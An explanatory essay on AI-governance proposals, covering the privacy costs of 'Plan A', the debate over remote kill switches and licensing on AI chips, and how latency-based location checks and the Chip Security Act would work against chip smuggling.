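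Without zero retention, somebody keeps a record, as most chatbot companies already do by default, but that doesn't mean a government is reading it. Today a company can offer zero retention to as many customers as it likes. Under Plan A's limits, it would have to keep records once the protected capacity was full. Those records could leak, and a court could order the company to produce them.

The planners probably want the limits because nobody can check a deleted record. A laboratory could disguise forbidden research as private conversation, and inspectors who arrived a month later would find nothing. Probabilistic retention is presumably a compromise in which the operator keeps a random sample. If it kept one conversation in a thousand, a person who had 3,000 conversations in a year would leave about three on file, while a secret project that ran five million jobs would leave about 5,000.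 That would be a good tradeoff for most users, but a single saved conversation could ruin a journalist or a dissident.

Kokotajlo replied to the essay at length and did not dispute these figures. He offered to accept "a much larger fraction" of inference with zero retention, which implies the fraction in the plan is small. The limits also weaken Alexander's comparison with medicines. If most inference had to leave a record, the records would together reveal far more than the states' prescription databases do.

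### What the plan requires and what it would make possible

Plan A requires equipment that can check what data centres are running, and records of most inference. It doesn't require officials to read citizens' conversations or companies to report what their users believe. To turn it into mass surveillance, a government would have to take further decisions, such as ending zero retention or passing the captured traffic to the police. But it would not have to build much, because the taps would already be in place and would cover nearly all advanced AI.

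For this reason, the essay's author calls zero retention "a completely detachable part of the plan" and expects governments to drop it. The planners worked out in detail how to stop either country from leaving the deal, but proposed nothing comparable to make either country respect its own citizens' privacy.

The omission is hard to repair, because the deal relies on each government's suspicion of the other. Washington has strong reason to find out whether Beijing is secretly training a more powerful model, and could threaten China's data centres if it is. But it has little reason to risk its own data centres to stop Beijing reading what Chinese users type, and Beijing has just as little reason to protect American users from Washington. Each government would, however, work hard to stop the other's inspectors from reading its companies' traffic. Users in both countries would therefore be protected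 from the other country's government but not from their own.

Another commenter argued more generally that any plan to spread power has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. The commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than to Plan A without zero retention. Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments holding power, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single dictator.

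Ryan Greenblatt, one of the planners, praised the plan in terms that support its critics. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would still be worthwhile if governments carried it out partially or badly. In his view, its core is verification and very strong transparency, and those two "suffice to go pretty far". That core does not include privacy for users. If Greenblatt is right, a government could drop the privacy rules and the rest of the plan would still work, so the plan's purpose would not force the government to keep them.

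In his reply, Kokotajlo conceded that America and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version without zero retention, though he thought the same objection applied to the other plans. He also wrote that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with much more inference under zero retention, by which he meant that it would still be better than the alternatives proposed so far.

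This admission is important because it means the planners don't consider the tight limits on private inference essential. A government that adopted the plan could loosen them and still slow the race. But Kokotajlo made the remark in a comment thread, where he said he was writing quickly and late at night, and it doesn't amend the plan. It also doesn't answer the point about detachability, because a government could withdraw a privacy rule just as easily if the rule were more generous.

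### The ban on open-weight models

People who don't trust a company or a government with their conversations can now download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Plan A's ban would leave them with no models newer than 2030. Alexander says this loss has nothing to do with surveillance, because Chinese companies, which make most open models, would stop training them.

He is right about how governments would enforce the ban, but his critics are more concerned about how it would affect users. Old open models would fall further behind each year, so anyone who wanted an up-to-date AI would have to use one in a monitored data centre. According to the essay, the ban would make this monitoring hard to escape.

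One commenter thought this loss was small because only a few technically skilled and unusually private people run their own models. The essay's author replied that open weights are useful to others too. A medium-sized company can run a model on servers it physically controls, and a consumer can buy access from a privacy-focused firm such as Tinfoil. Private options may protect even people who never use them, as strong encryption does. If a reasonable share of the public encrypts its messages, the government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt. Everyone else knows they can switch to it if the government takes an interest in them.

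The first half of the encryption argument depends on many people using self-hosted AI, which isn't the case yet. The second half holds even if almost nobody uses it today, as long as a usable model is available when someone needs it, such as a dissident whose government turns hostile.

However, lifting the ban would restore less of this than the essay suggests. If all AI chips were in registered data centres, a medium-sized company could no longer keep a rack of them on its own premises, and a privacy firm's servers would be in an inspected building like everyone else's. Unless the chip rules also changed, lifting the ban would mainly benefit people whose models are small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware.

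The ban is meant to prevent misuse. Alexander recalls that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared that hackers and terrorists would use it, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. That remedy is not available for open-weight models. One commenter on the essay expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if there were no ban. A planner replied that they probably would eventually, but that the defences the scenario describes for the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. The planners could therefore give up the ban, but they would then depend on those defences working.

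Supporters also doubt that open-weight models have much of a future anyway. One such commenter asked the essay's author how likely it was that people could still run competitive open models at home throughout the period of fastest AI progress. The author put the odds at "pretty low" but saw no reason to stop fighting for open models. The commenter replied that the essay had made Plan A sound uniquely bad for privacy, when its main complaint was about a ban that was likely even without the plan. That is a fair criticism of the essay's emphasis, but losing open models would still matter, and a treaty would make the loss much harder to reverse. The Chinese government has not acted against open models so far, and its draft export controls largely exempt them.

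Instead of open models, Plan A relies on a duty to publish research. The same commenter thought that firms with equally good models would compete on privacy rather than quality. For example, European governments might want to process state secrets on a European AI, and would audit one another to make sure none was spying on it. The essay's author doubted that Europe would open such a system to foreigners, and was not reassured by a choice between EU, Chinese and US regulators.

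Alexander is also sceptical. He writes that foreign companies always comply when the US government tells them to block American users, so in practice it could keep its citizens off foreign AI without something like China's Great Firewall. Users could get round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Only technically skilled people would manage this, but he notes that they are the people who could have run an open-weight model in the first place.

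### The spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, listed Plan A's main restrictions and concluded that they violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. His objection is more political than legal. He wants AI safety to preserve a private, decentralised society in which power is divided among companies, citizens and governments, and he thinks Plan A would do the opposite. He grants that the planners are sincere and tried to avoid authoritarianism, but says that people with good intentions built many of the twentieth century's authoritarian systems.

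Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse Plan A as written but wants governments to consider it seriously, replies that free countries already violate the spirit of both amendments far more, and for worse reasons, citing income tax reporting, the war on drugs and Covid lockdowns. He considers it plainly hyperbolic to equate limits on compute with fascism or communism. He also objects that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI advances rapidly and nothing goes badly wrong.

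The comparison with fascism overreaches, but Mowshowitz's examples can also support the concern about surveillance. Governments have kept the tax reporting and the drug war for generations, and he would like to roll back much of that intrusion. If temporary or well-meant powers tend to last, that is a reason to be careful about creating new ones. He acknowledges that Plan A "raises obvious dangers from centralization and expansion of government power".

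Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, warned that a state could expand its power in the name of transparency. According to Hamamoto, the planners answered that Washington already has strong powers over AI companies through export controls and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, and that transparency would let the public see how officials used those powers. But one planner agreed that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

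Naam and the essay reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite forecasts. Naam thinks a sudden leap to superintelligence is improbable, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of one together with a risk of losing control. So he sees the plan as giving governments great power to meet a threat that probably doesn't exist. The essay takes seriously the possibility that AI will run the economy, and presents the plan as dangerous for that reason. Evidence of rapid progress would therefore weaken Naam's objection but strengthen the essay's, because the more people do through AI, the more a tap on it can reveal about them.

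Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which forecast to believe. He would side with the critics if AI were an ordinary technology, and would be closer to the planners if superintelligence were coming by 2030. He considers Plan A's threat to destroy compute much safer than a power to cut off selected people while exempting oneself, because the threat, if it worked, would stop everyone's AI at once, including that of the government that used it. This distinction bears on the 2023 worry about forbidden minds, since a whitelist of approved models would be a selective power.

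## The case against any control built into the chip

Nvidia, some security specialists and the Chinese government object to the control mechanism itself, while the critics of Plan A worry mostly about what a government would do with it. In the first group's view, a chip that an outsider can track or switch off has a back door, whatever the outsider's purpose. In computer security, a back door is a hidden way past a system's normal protections. Supporters of chip controls reply that a function everyone knows about doesn't fit that definition because it isn't hidden.

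### Nvidia and the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier.

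The regulator published no test result and described no particular flaw. Its announcement, as reported in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), relied on remarks by unnamed American experts. They had supposedly said that the technology for tracking and shutting down Nvidia's chips was mature, which does not mean that the H20 contained it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

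A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out, but the suspicion may still have reduced Nvidia's sales. By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the notices don't prove that officials believed the H20 had a back door.

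China had better grounds to suspect American intentions than to suspect the H20. Within a week of the summons, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, confirmed to Bloomberg that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for "better location-tracking" (Taipei Times, 2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, had gone further and was preparing a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence, Reuters reported.

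Nvidia set out its position that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its processors run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and the post argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It also argues that governments and companies hurried to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws when researchers found them in ordinary processors, so it would be perverse to add flaws on purpose. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with "find my phone" because that is optional software that the owner controls.

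The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar case against the Chip Security Act, the bill on verifying chips' locations. American and allied buyers use the same chips as everyone else, so an enemy who learned to exploit the mechanism could locate chips in military and government systems, or perhaps disable them. People could die if the systems that depended on those chips had no safe way to fail. Old chips might also keep the weakness long after engineers had removed it from new ones.

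Some of this applies only to very broad rules. A control confined to data-centre chips would not affect the processor inside a CT scanner. But a hospital that used a cloud service to analyse its scans would still depend on chips that someone else could stop.

Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking chips but not on halting them remotely. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an "optional service" for data-centre owners, and repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. Mujtaba, writing for the hardware site Wccftech, reported a company statement that neither Nvidia nor any "remote actor" could disable one of its GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software, so that they can verify the chips' identity and location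 for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporters who called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive conceded in written testimony to a Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The company was under pressure over reports that its best chips had reached China. Still, a year earlier it had defended software tracking by saying that customers could refuse it, and many foreign customers now can't. Only two parts of the 2025 position remain. Nvidia does its tracking in software, and nobody can use that tracking to stop a chip from working.

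### A licence that expires

An owner could block a remote command to halt a chip by unplugging the network cable. A chip that stops unless someone renews its permission is harder to get around. A 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute, proposed a version of this design called offline licensing, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes and criticises. Each licence would allow a chip a certain amount of processing, after which the user would need another.

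In general terms, the manufacturer stores a public key in the chip, and a licensing authority keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a short file. The file names the chip and states how much work the chip may do or until what date it may run. The operator loads the file, and the chip checks the signature and starts counting down. Nobody can forge a valid file without the private key, and a file for one chip won't work on another. The operator can load the file from a memory stick, so the chip never has to be online.

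When the licence lapses, the chip can shut down or slow down, depending on the design, until it gets a new licence. The signer learns which chips are asking for renewal and roughly how much they have been used, but not what they have been calculating, so the surveillance is mild. The danger is that the signer may refuse to sign a new licence or be unable to. If a cyber-attack took the licensing office offline for long enough, every chip that depended on it would stop when its licence expired. Longer licences would make such stoppages rarer, but a government that wanted to halt the chips would have to wait longer for existing licences to run out.

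The signer could be the manufacturer, the owner's government, a rival government or some combination. Requiring several signatures can raise the risk as well as lower it. In the table, each signer is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in a given month, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Chance of an unwanted stop in a month |
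|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Both of two | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| Either of two | 2 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five signatures seems best in theory, provided the signers are independent. Five agencies that answer to the same president would probably all refuse to sign together. An arrangement that protects owners from one signer's arbitrary refusal also prevents any one signer from acting alone. Plan A needs each government to be able to stop the other's chips without anyone's agreement, so each government's signature would have to be mandatory for the other's chips. A panel of neutral countries would make the system safer but would remove the threat of a unilateral shutdown, which the deal relies on.

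RAND also proposed limiting which other chips a chip can exchange data with. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law treats this as another potential back door. But if the factory set the limit permanently, no outsider could change it, and most arguments against remote control would not apply. The extra circuitry could still contain mistakes, as any circuitry can.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

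The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The name is based on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Either country could destroy the other's new AI capacity, but would expect to lose its own in return.

The planners want a way to destroy the new chips so that, if the deal collapsed, the race would not restart with far more compute than before. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs how much worse that faster race would be. Someone who thinks the present course is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction has little to lose from a faster race. But if the risk on the present course is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosive acceleration, the failed deal could cause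 the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

If the deal began in 2029 and failed five years later, destroying everything built in between would leave less than half of 1 per cent of the world's compute, by the planners' figures. The economy would not simply go back to how it was in 2029, because companies would have reorganised around machines that no longer worked.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that either the American or the Chinese government could use such a control for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and cripple everyone's compute to gain a relative advantage. Or Beijing might refuse to sign the deal because a "senile or unstable" American president could trigger the destruction on impulse. Either government could also use the mere threat of a halt to win a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

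The China example also shows a gap in Buterin's view that such a threat is safer than a power to cut off selected people. Two countries can lose the same chips and suffer very different harm.

The essay's author also thinks the nuclear comparison fails on detection. Radar stations can see missiles coming, and each side knows that the other can see them. The sign that a rival is on the verge of a dangerous AI breakthrough would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Leaders would therefore expect the power to stop chips to be less likely to be used for its proper purpose and more likely to be used for some other one. Stopping chips also kills nobody directly, so a leader might order it in a crisis that would never justify a nuclear strike. The author hints at this difference by imagining a "quick and bloodless" attack.

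Kokotajlo replies to the essay that even a deal without rules for settling disputes would improve on the status quo, but this doesn't address unrelated uses. Halting chips by letting their licences lapse might help a little, because a government that reconsidered the next day could reverse the halt, which it couldn't do after bombing a data centre. But a frightened rival might not trust a reversible halt, since engineers with physical possession of the stopped chips could try to unlock them.

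### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both cite the Clipper chip as proof that governments should not build access for themselves into hardware. The US National Security Agency developed the chip, and the Clinton administration announced it in 1993. It encrypted phone calls and data but gave the police a way to decrypt them.

Every Clipper chip had its own secret key. The government split each key in half and gave one half to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the identity, get the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies and combine them to decrypt the call.

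In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to check that the field was genuine. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the call, and the police would find nothing they could use. The flaw let users keep the government out, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is wrong to say that it allowed unauthorised access through the back door.

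The project failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted the chip. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not examine it properly, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could unlock. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and political support faded. Splitting the keys between two agencies did little to reassure the public, because both belonged to the same administration.

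The Clipper chip is a weak precedent for the privacy of AI users. A stolen decryption key exposes what people said, including in any old calls the thief has recorded, and the victims may never find out. Stealing a location signal is also harmful, but it reveals only where some hardware is. A stolen halting key reveals no information, and the chip's owner would notice its use immediately, though by then a hospital or a power company might have lost a service it needed.

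Clipper is a better precedent for two other worries. The first is that the people a control targets will get round it. A chip smuggler has the hardware for years and has far more money at stake than Blaze did. The second is that customers will avoid a product if they think a foreign government has power over it. The H20 episode suggests that they may do so before anyone has shown that it does.

### Open functions and hidden ones

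*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that the comparison with Clipper fails. It says that software could check a chip's location without new hardware, that it would have no access to the data on the chip, and that companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme. These are good answers to objections about location checks, but not to objections about remote halting, which could do great damage without reading any data.

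The group replies by quoting the bill, which bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". Foster, who had wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, is now a co-sponsor. But the group goes too far in saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The quoted words mean only that this law does not require them, so a later law still could. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate version would have two departments study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which sounds very much like a first step towards a kill switch.

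Nvidia has a commercial motive for its objection because, as the Action Fund observes, chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could build the tracking his bill requires, at a time when their trade association was calling it "potentially infeasible". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine that reported the claim. Nvidia could still be right about security, since none of this bears on whether a kill switch would be safe.

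The better reply is that experts can audit a narrow function once its designers have published it. As a small example, Nvidia has made the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines open source, so that operators can check what it collects, according to Converge Digest, a trade publication. A licence could work the same way, with a public design, a public list of signers and a log of every refusal. Outsiders could then attack the design before anyone depended on it, as Blaze attacked Clipper.

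But an audit of the published function can't show that the chip contains nothing else, because a modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for a buyer to inspect. In 2025 Nvidia could deny that its chips had a back door, but it had no simple way to prove this to a suspicious regulator. The same problem would exist without any chip controls, so it is not an argument against open controls in particular. But it would make a treaty harder, because Chinese inspectors would have to satisfy themselves that an American chip had the agreed off switch and no other.

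### Power over other countries' computing

Publication also doesn't change who holds the key. Vipra argued in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) that these mechanisms would be a problem even if they leaked no private data. All of the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology for some part of their production, so the US government could make a built-in control a condition of export without any other country's agreement. One government could then decide what advanced AI training is allowed anywhere in the world.

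Export controls already give the United States much of this power, but mostly before chips are delivered. A country that has bought its chips can keep using them after a dispute with Washington. If the chips needed an American signature every month, the United States could disable them by withholding it, and the country's hospitals, universities and ministries would always have a reason to avoid a dispute.

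Vipra also expects such controls to be used beyond their original purpose, as when police acquire facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. The use of Fleet Intelligence has already expanded, though less drastically. Nvidia introduced it as an optional way to spot overheating and faulty parts, and within a year made it compulsory for many foreign companies as a check on smuggling. Nvidia made this change under political pressure, without a new law requiring it.

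Supporters say hardware controls could let rival states verify an agreement without trusting each other. Vipra replies that other countries could not tell whether the United States was also making unmonitored chips or had kept a secret way into the monitoring. Plan A tries to address the worry about unmonitored chips by having each side's auditors inspect the other's factories. Vipra's deeper objection is that states need some trust before they sign an agreement, and that unilateral controls use up that trust.

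The controls may also defeat their own purpose by pushing other countries to make chips without them. If AI is as valuable as Washington believes, China has every reason to build chips that no foreigner can stop, and India and the European Union are already investing in open chip designs to reduce their dependence. In Vipra's view, the controls would then fail at their original purpose while governments and companies kept the new powers. This forecast is less plausible for now because the industry is concentrated, and a country can't quickly replace TSMC or ASML. Giving the buyer's government its own signature might ease the resentment. But if that signature were enough to keep the chips running, Washington could no longer stop them, and if Washington's signature were still required, the buyer would only gain a second way to have its chips switched off.

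## What checking a chip's location reveals

Location verification is the mildest of the controls that involve the chip itself, and the closest to becoming American law. It establishes only whether a chip is in the location given on its export licence. Congress has been considering a bill to require such checks since May 2025, and the bill's language appeared in the annual defence bill in December 2026.

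### From a delay to a distance

The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. One check has five steps.

1. The checker sets up a "landmark server" in a known place and protects it from tampering.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
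3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number.
5. The server halves the delay and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops an operator from preparing answers in advance, and the signature stops some other machine from answering in the chip's place.

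Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a chip's licence lists its location as Singapore, and a server there gets a signed reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but none of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. A cautious checker would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The radius would then grow to 750 km and the minimum time from Shenzhen would fall to about 17 milliseconds, still much longer than the 5 milliseconds measured.

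Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one. If a server in Kuala Lumpur also got a reply from the same chip within 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements this way and notes that the extra accuracy matters most for buyers near the border of a restricted country. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China.

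Signing time, network congestion, and cables that rarely run straight all add to the measured delay. They make the circle larger than it needs to be, but they can't make a distant chip look close.

### What the check cannot show

A long delay proves almost nothing about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because an operator can always add delay but can't make the signal travel faster. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building across the street from the server. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but not that it is in China.

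A chip that stops responding to location checks may be on its way to a smuggler's customer, or it may be broken, switched off or in a warehouse. An investigator would have to go and look. The check is still useful, because ten thousand chips that all stop responding a week after delivery are a much better lead than a sales record.

Location checks also depend on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who copied the key could leave a cheap computer with the copy in Singapore, ship the chip to Shenzhen and pass every check. Firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, is another weak point. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the H100 appears to block attempts to reinstall old firmware, but probably not securely enough.

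Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. INF Tech of Shanghai used Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and those chips could have passed a location check every day. Location checks therefore can't replace the remote-access rules that Washington adopted in November 2026, which require far more information about customers.

### What the checker learns

Whoever runs the server learns from a successful check which chip answered, when it answered and roughly where it was. The network address may also identify the chip's operator. The messages carry no user data. IAPS describes the pings as empty, and the check does not require information about what the chip is calculating or for whom. A log of location checks would not show, for example, that someone had asked a chatbot about an illness.

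The log would reveal more about companies, especially over time. Thousands of replies from one site would show roughly how much computing power a company owned. Gaps would show when it switched machines off or moved them, and a sudden increase would reveal an expansion it might not have announced. A competitor would pay for this information, and so would a foreign military if some of the chips belonged to an army. A checker could reduce the exposure by deleting each measurement once the chip had passed and keeping only the date and the result.

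How much the US government learns also depends on who runs the servers. If the manufacturer runs them, the government needs to see only the failed checks, but if the government runs them, it gets the whole log. The buyer's own government could also run a server and share only the results, but then Washington would have to trust that government.

### Audits, satellites and hidden trackers

An inspector who visits the building can read serial numbers and see that the chips are there, which is better evidence than a ping's delay. The inspector also sees the cooling, the cabling, the security arrangements and perhaps the names of customers on the racks. A visit is therefore more intrusive for the company than a ping, but it happens much less often and needs no new function in the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits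 when it should require unannounced ones, as in nuclear inspections, because people with warning can hide violations first. A dishonest buyer could, for instance, borrow chips for the day.

Satellite positioning works badly indoors because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are also easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If it did work, it would expose more than the delay method, since it can place a receiver within a few metres, while the exporter only needs to know which country the chip is in.

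American officials have also secretly put physical trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China, Reuters reported in August 2025. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, officials attached large trackers to the boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Traders in China told Reuters that they routinely searched shipments for trackers.

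A hidden tracker reports a shipment's location precisely, and its target cannot object or check what it transmits. Many people who dislike chip controls might still prefer it to a delay check, because officials use it on a few shipments they already suspect. A delay check is done openly and gives only a rough location, but it applies to every chip, including those of honest buyers. Which of the two is more like surveillance depends on whether a person objects more to secrecy or to universal coverage.

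### Working versions and their cost

Most of the technology for checking a chip's location already exists. IAPS reports a successful but rudimentary prototype for the H100. The demonstration used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer, so a checker may not have to build its own. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet uses something similar to protect its in-house chips from theft (*Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

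A check's accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 km because its nearest landmark was farther away. The tests identified each chip by small physical differences between chips, not by Nvidia's key. This gives a weaker guarantee but works on rented chips whose security features the customer can't reach. Either result would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a 298 km margin would not show whether a chip in Hanoi was in Vietnam or China.

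The costs are small. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and even the higher figure is only about the price of 310 H100s.

Estimates of how long it would take vary more. IAPS thought six months might be enough, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The shorter estimate may be realistic for an update that honest customers install. A check that can resist a chip's owner who wants to cheat could take much longer to develop.

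Nvidia's own system also uses delays, measured from servers that Nvidia runs. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that many foreign cloud companies must now use. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

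Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check needs, because data-centre owners also use it to monitor how their chips are performing. Performance records don't contain prompts, but if thousands of chips ran continuously at full load for weeks, an analyst might well guess that their operator was training a model. A company that installs the software to prove where its chips are may therefore also show Nvidia something about how it uses them. A law that required only a location ping would expose less than the product already on the market.

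### How many chips smugglers have moved

Transformer collected evidence that AI chips had been diverted, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". New York Times reporters had found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Singapore had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips on their way to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times had found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months.

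Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual method to Transformer. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Estimates of the total vary widely. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is also very uncertain. It is higher partly because it covers all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 and counts a newer, faster chip as more than one H100. As a rough check on both, the Financial Times figure of $1 billion would buy 25,000 H100s at $40,000 each, or 100,000 a year if the pace continued. Smuggled chips often cost more than that, so the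 real number may have been lower.

These figures all support the claim that smuggling is a large business, but they are too uncertain to show whether it is growing or whether enforcement is working. Location checks would help, because an authority could count the chips that had stopped responding. They would not help with chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the update.

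### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on May 15, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its lead sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

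As Huizenga introduced it, the *Chip Security Act* required that, within 180 days, every advanced AI chip have a location verification function before export. The Commerce Department would then study further functions, including workload verification and ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The department could choose functions to serve any foreign policy goal it thought appropriate, and it would have to require any it found suitable. Critics who see location checks as a first step towards something worse could have cited this text as proof.

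The bill has since become milder. A House draft of the *Chip Security Act* from July 2025 let exporters use audits or company certificates instead of pings. Huizenga also drafted an amendment that would have attached the Act to an earlier defence bill (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the text to the next defence bill.

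| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What the exporter's mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Means | Any, but built into the chip or added to it | Audits, company certificates, pings or others | The same |
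| Kill switches and geofencing | No exclusion | Not required | Not required |
| Changes to hardware for location checks | No exclusion | Not required | Not required |
| Government record of each chip's location and end-user | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The change in what exporters must verify is good for privacy. An exporter now only has to show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, rather than know where it is, and the delay method is well suited to that. However, the Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the list of destinations of concern.

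The June text's clause on kill switches covers any "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work more slowly, outside an approved area, so excluding it keeps location checks separate from shutdowns. The text also omits workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of methods to study. But the list still ends with any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce may later require what it finds, so workload verification could return without a new law.

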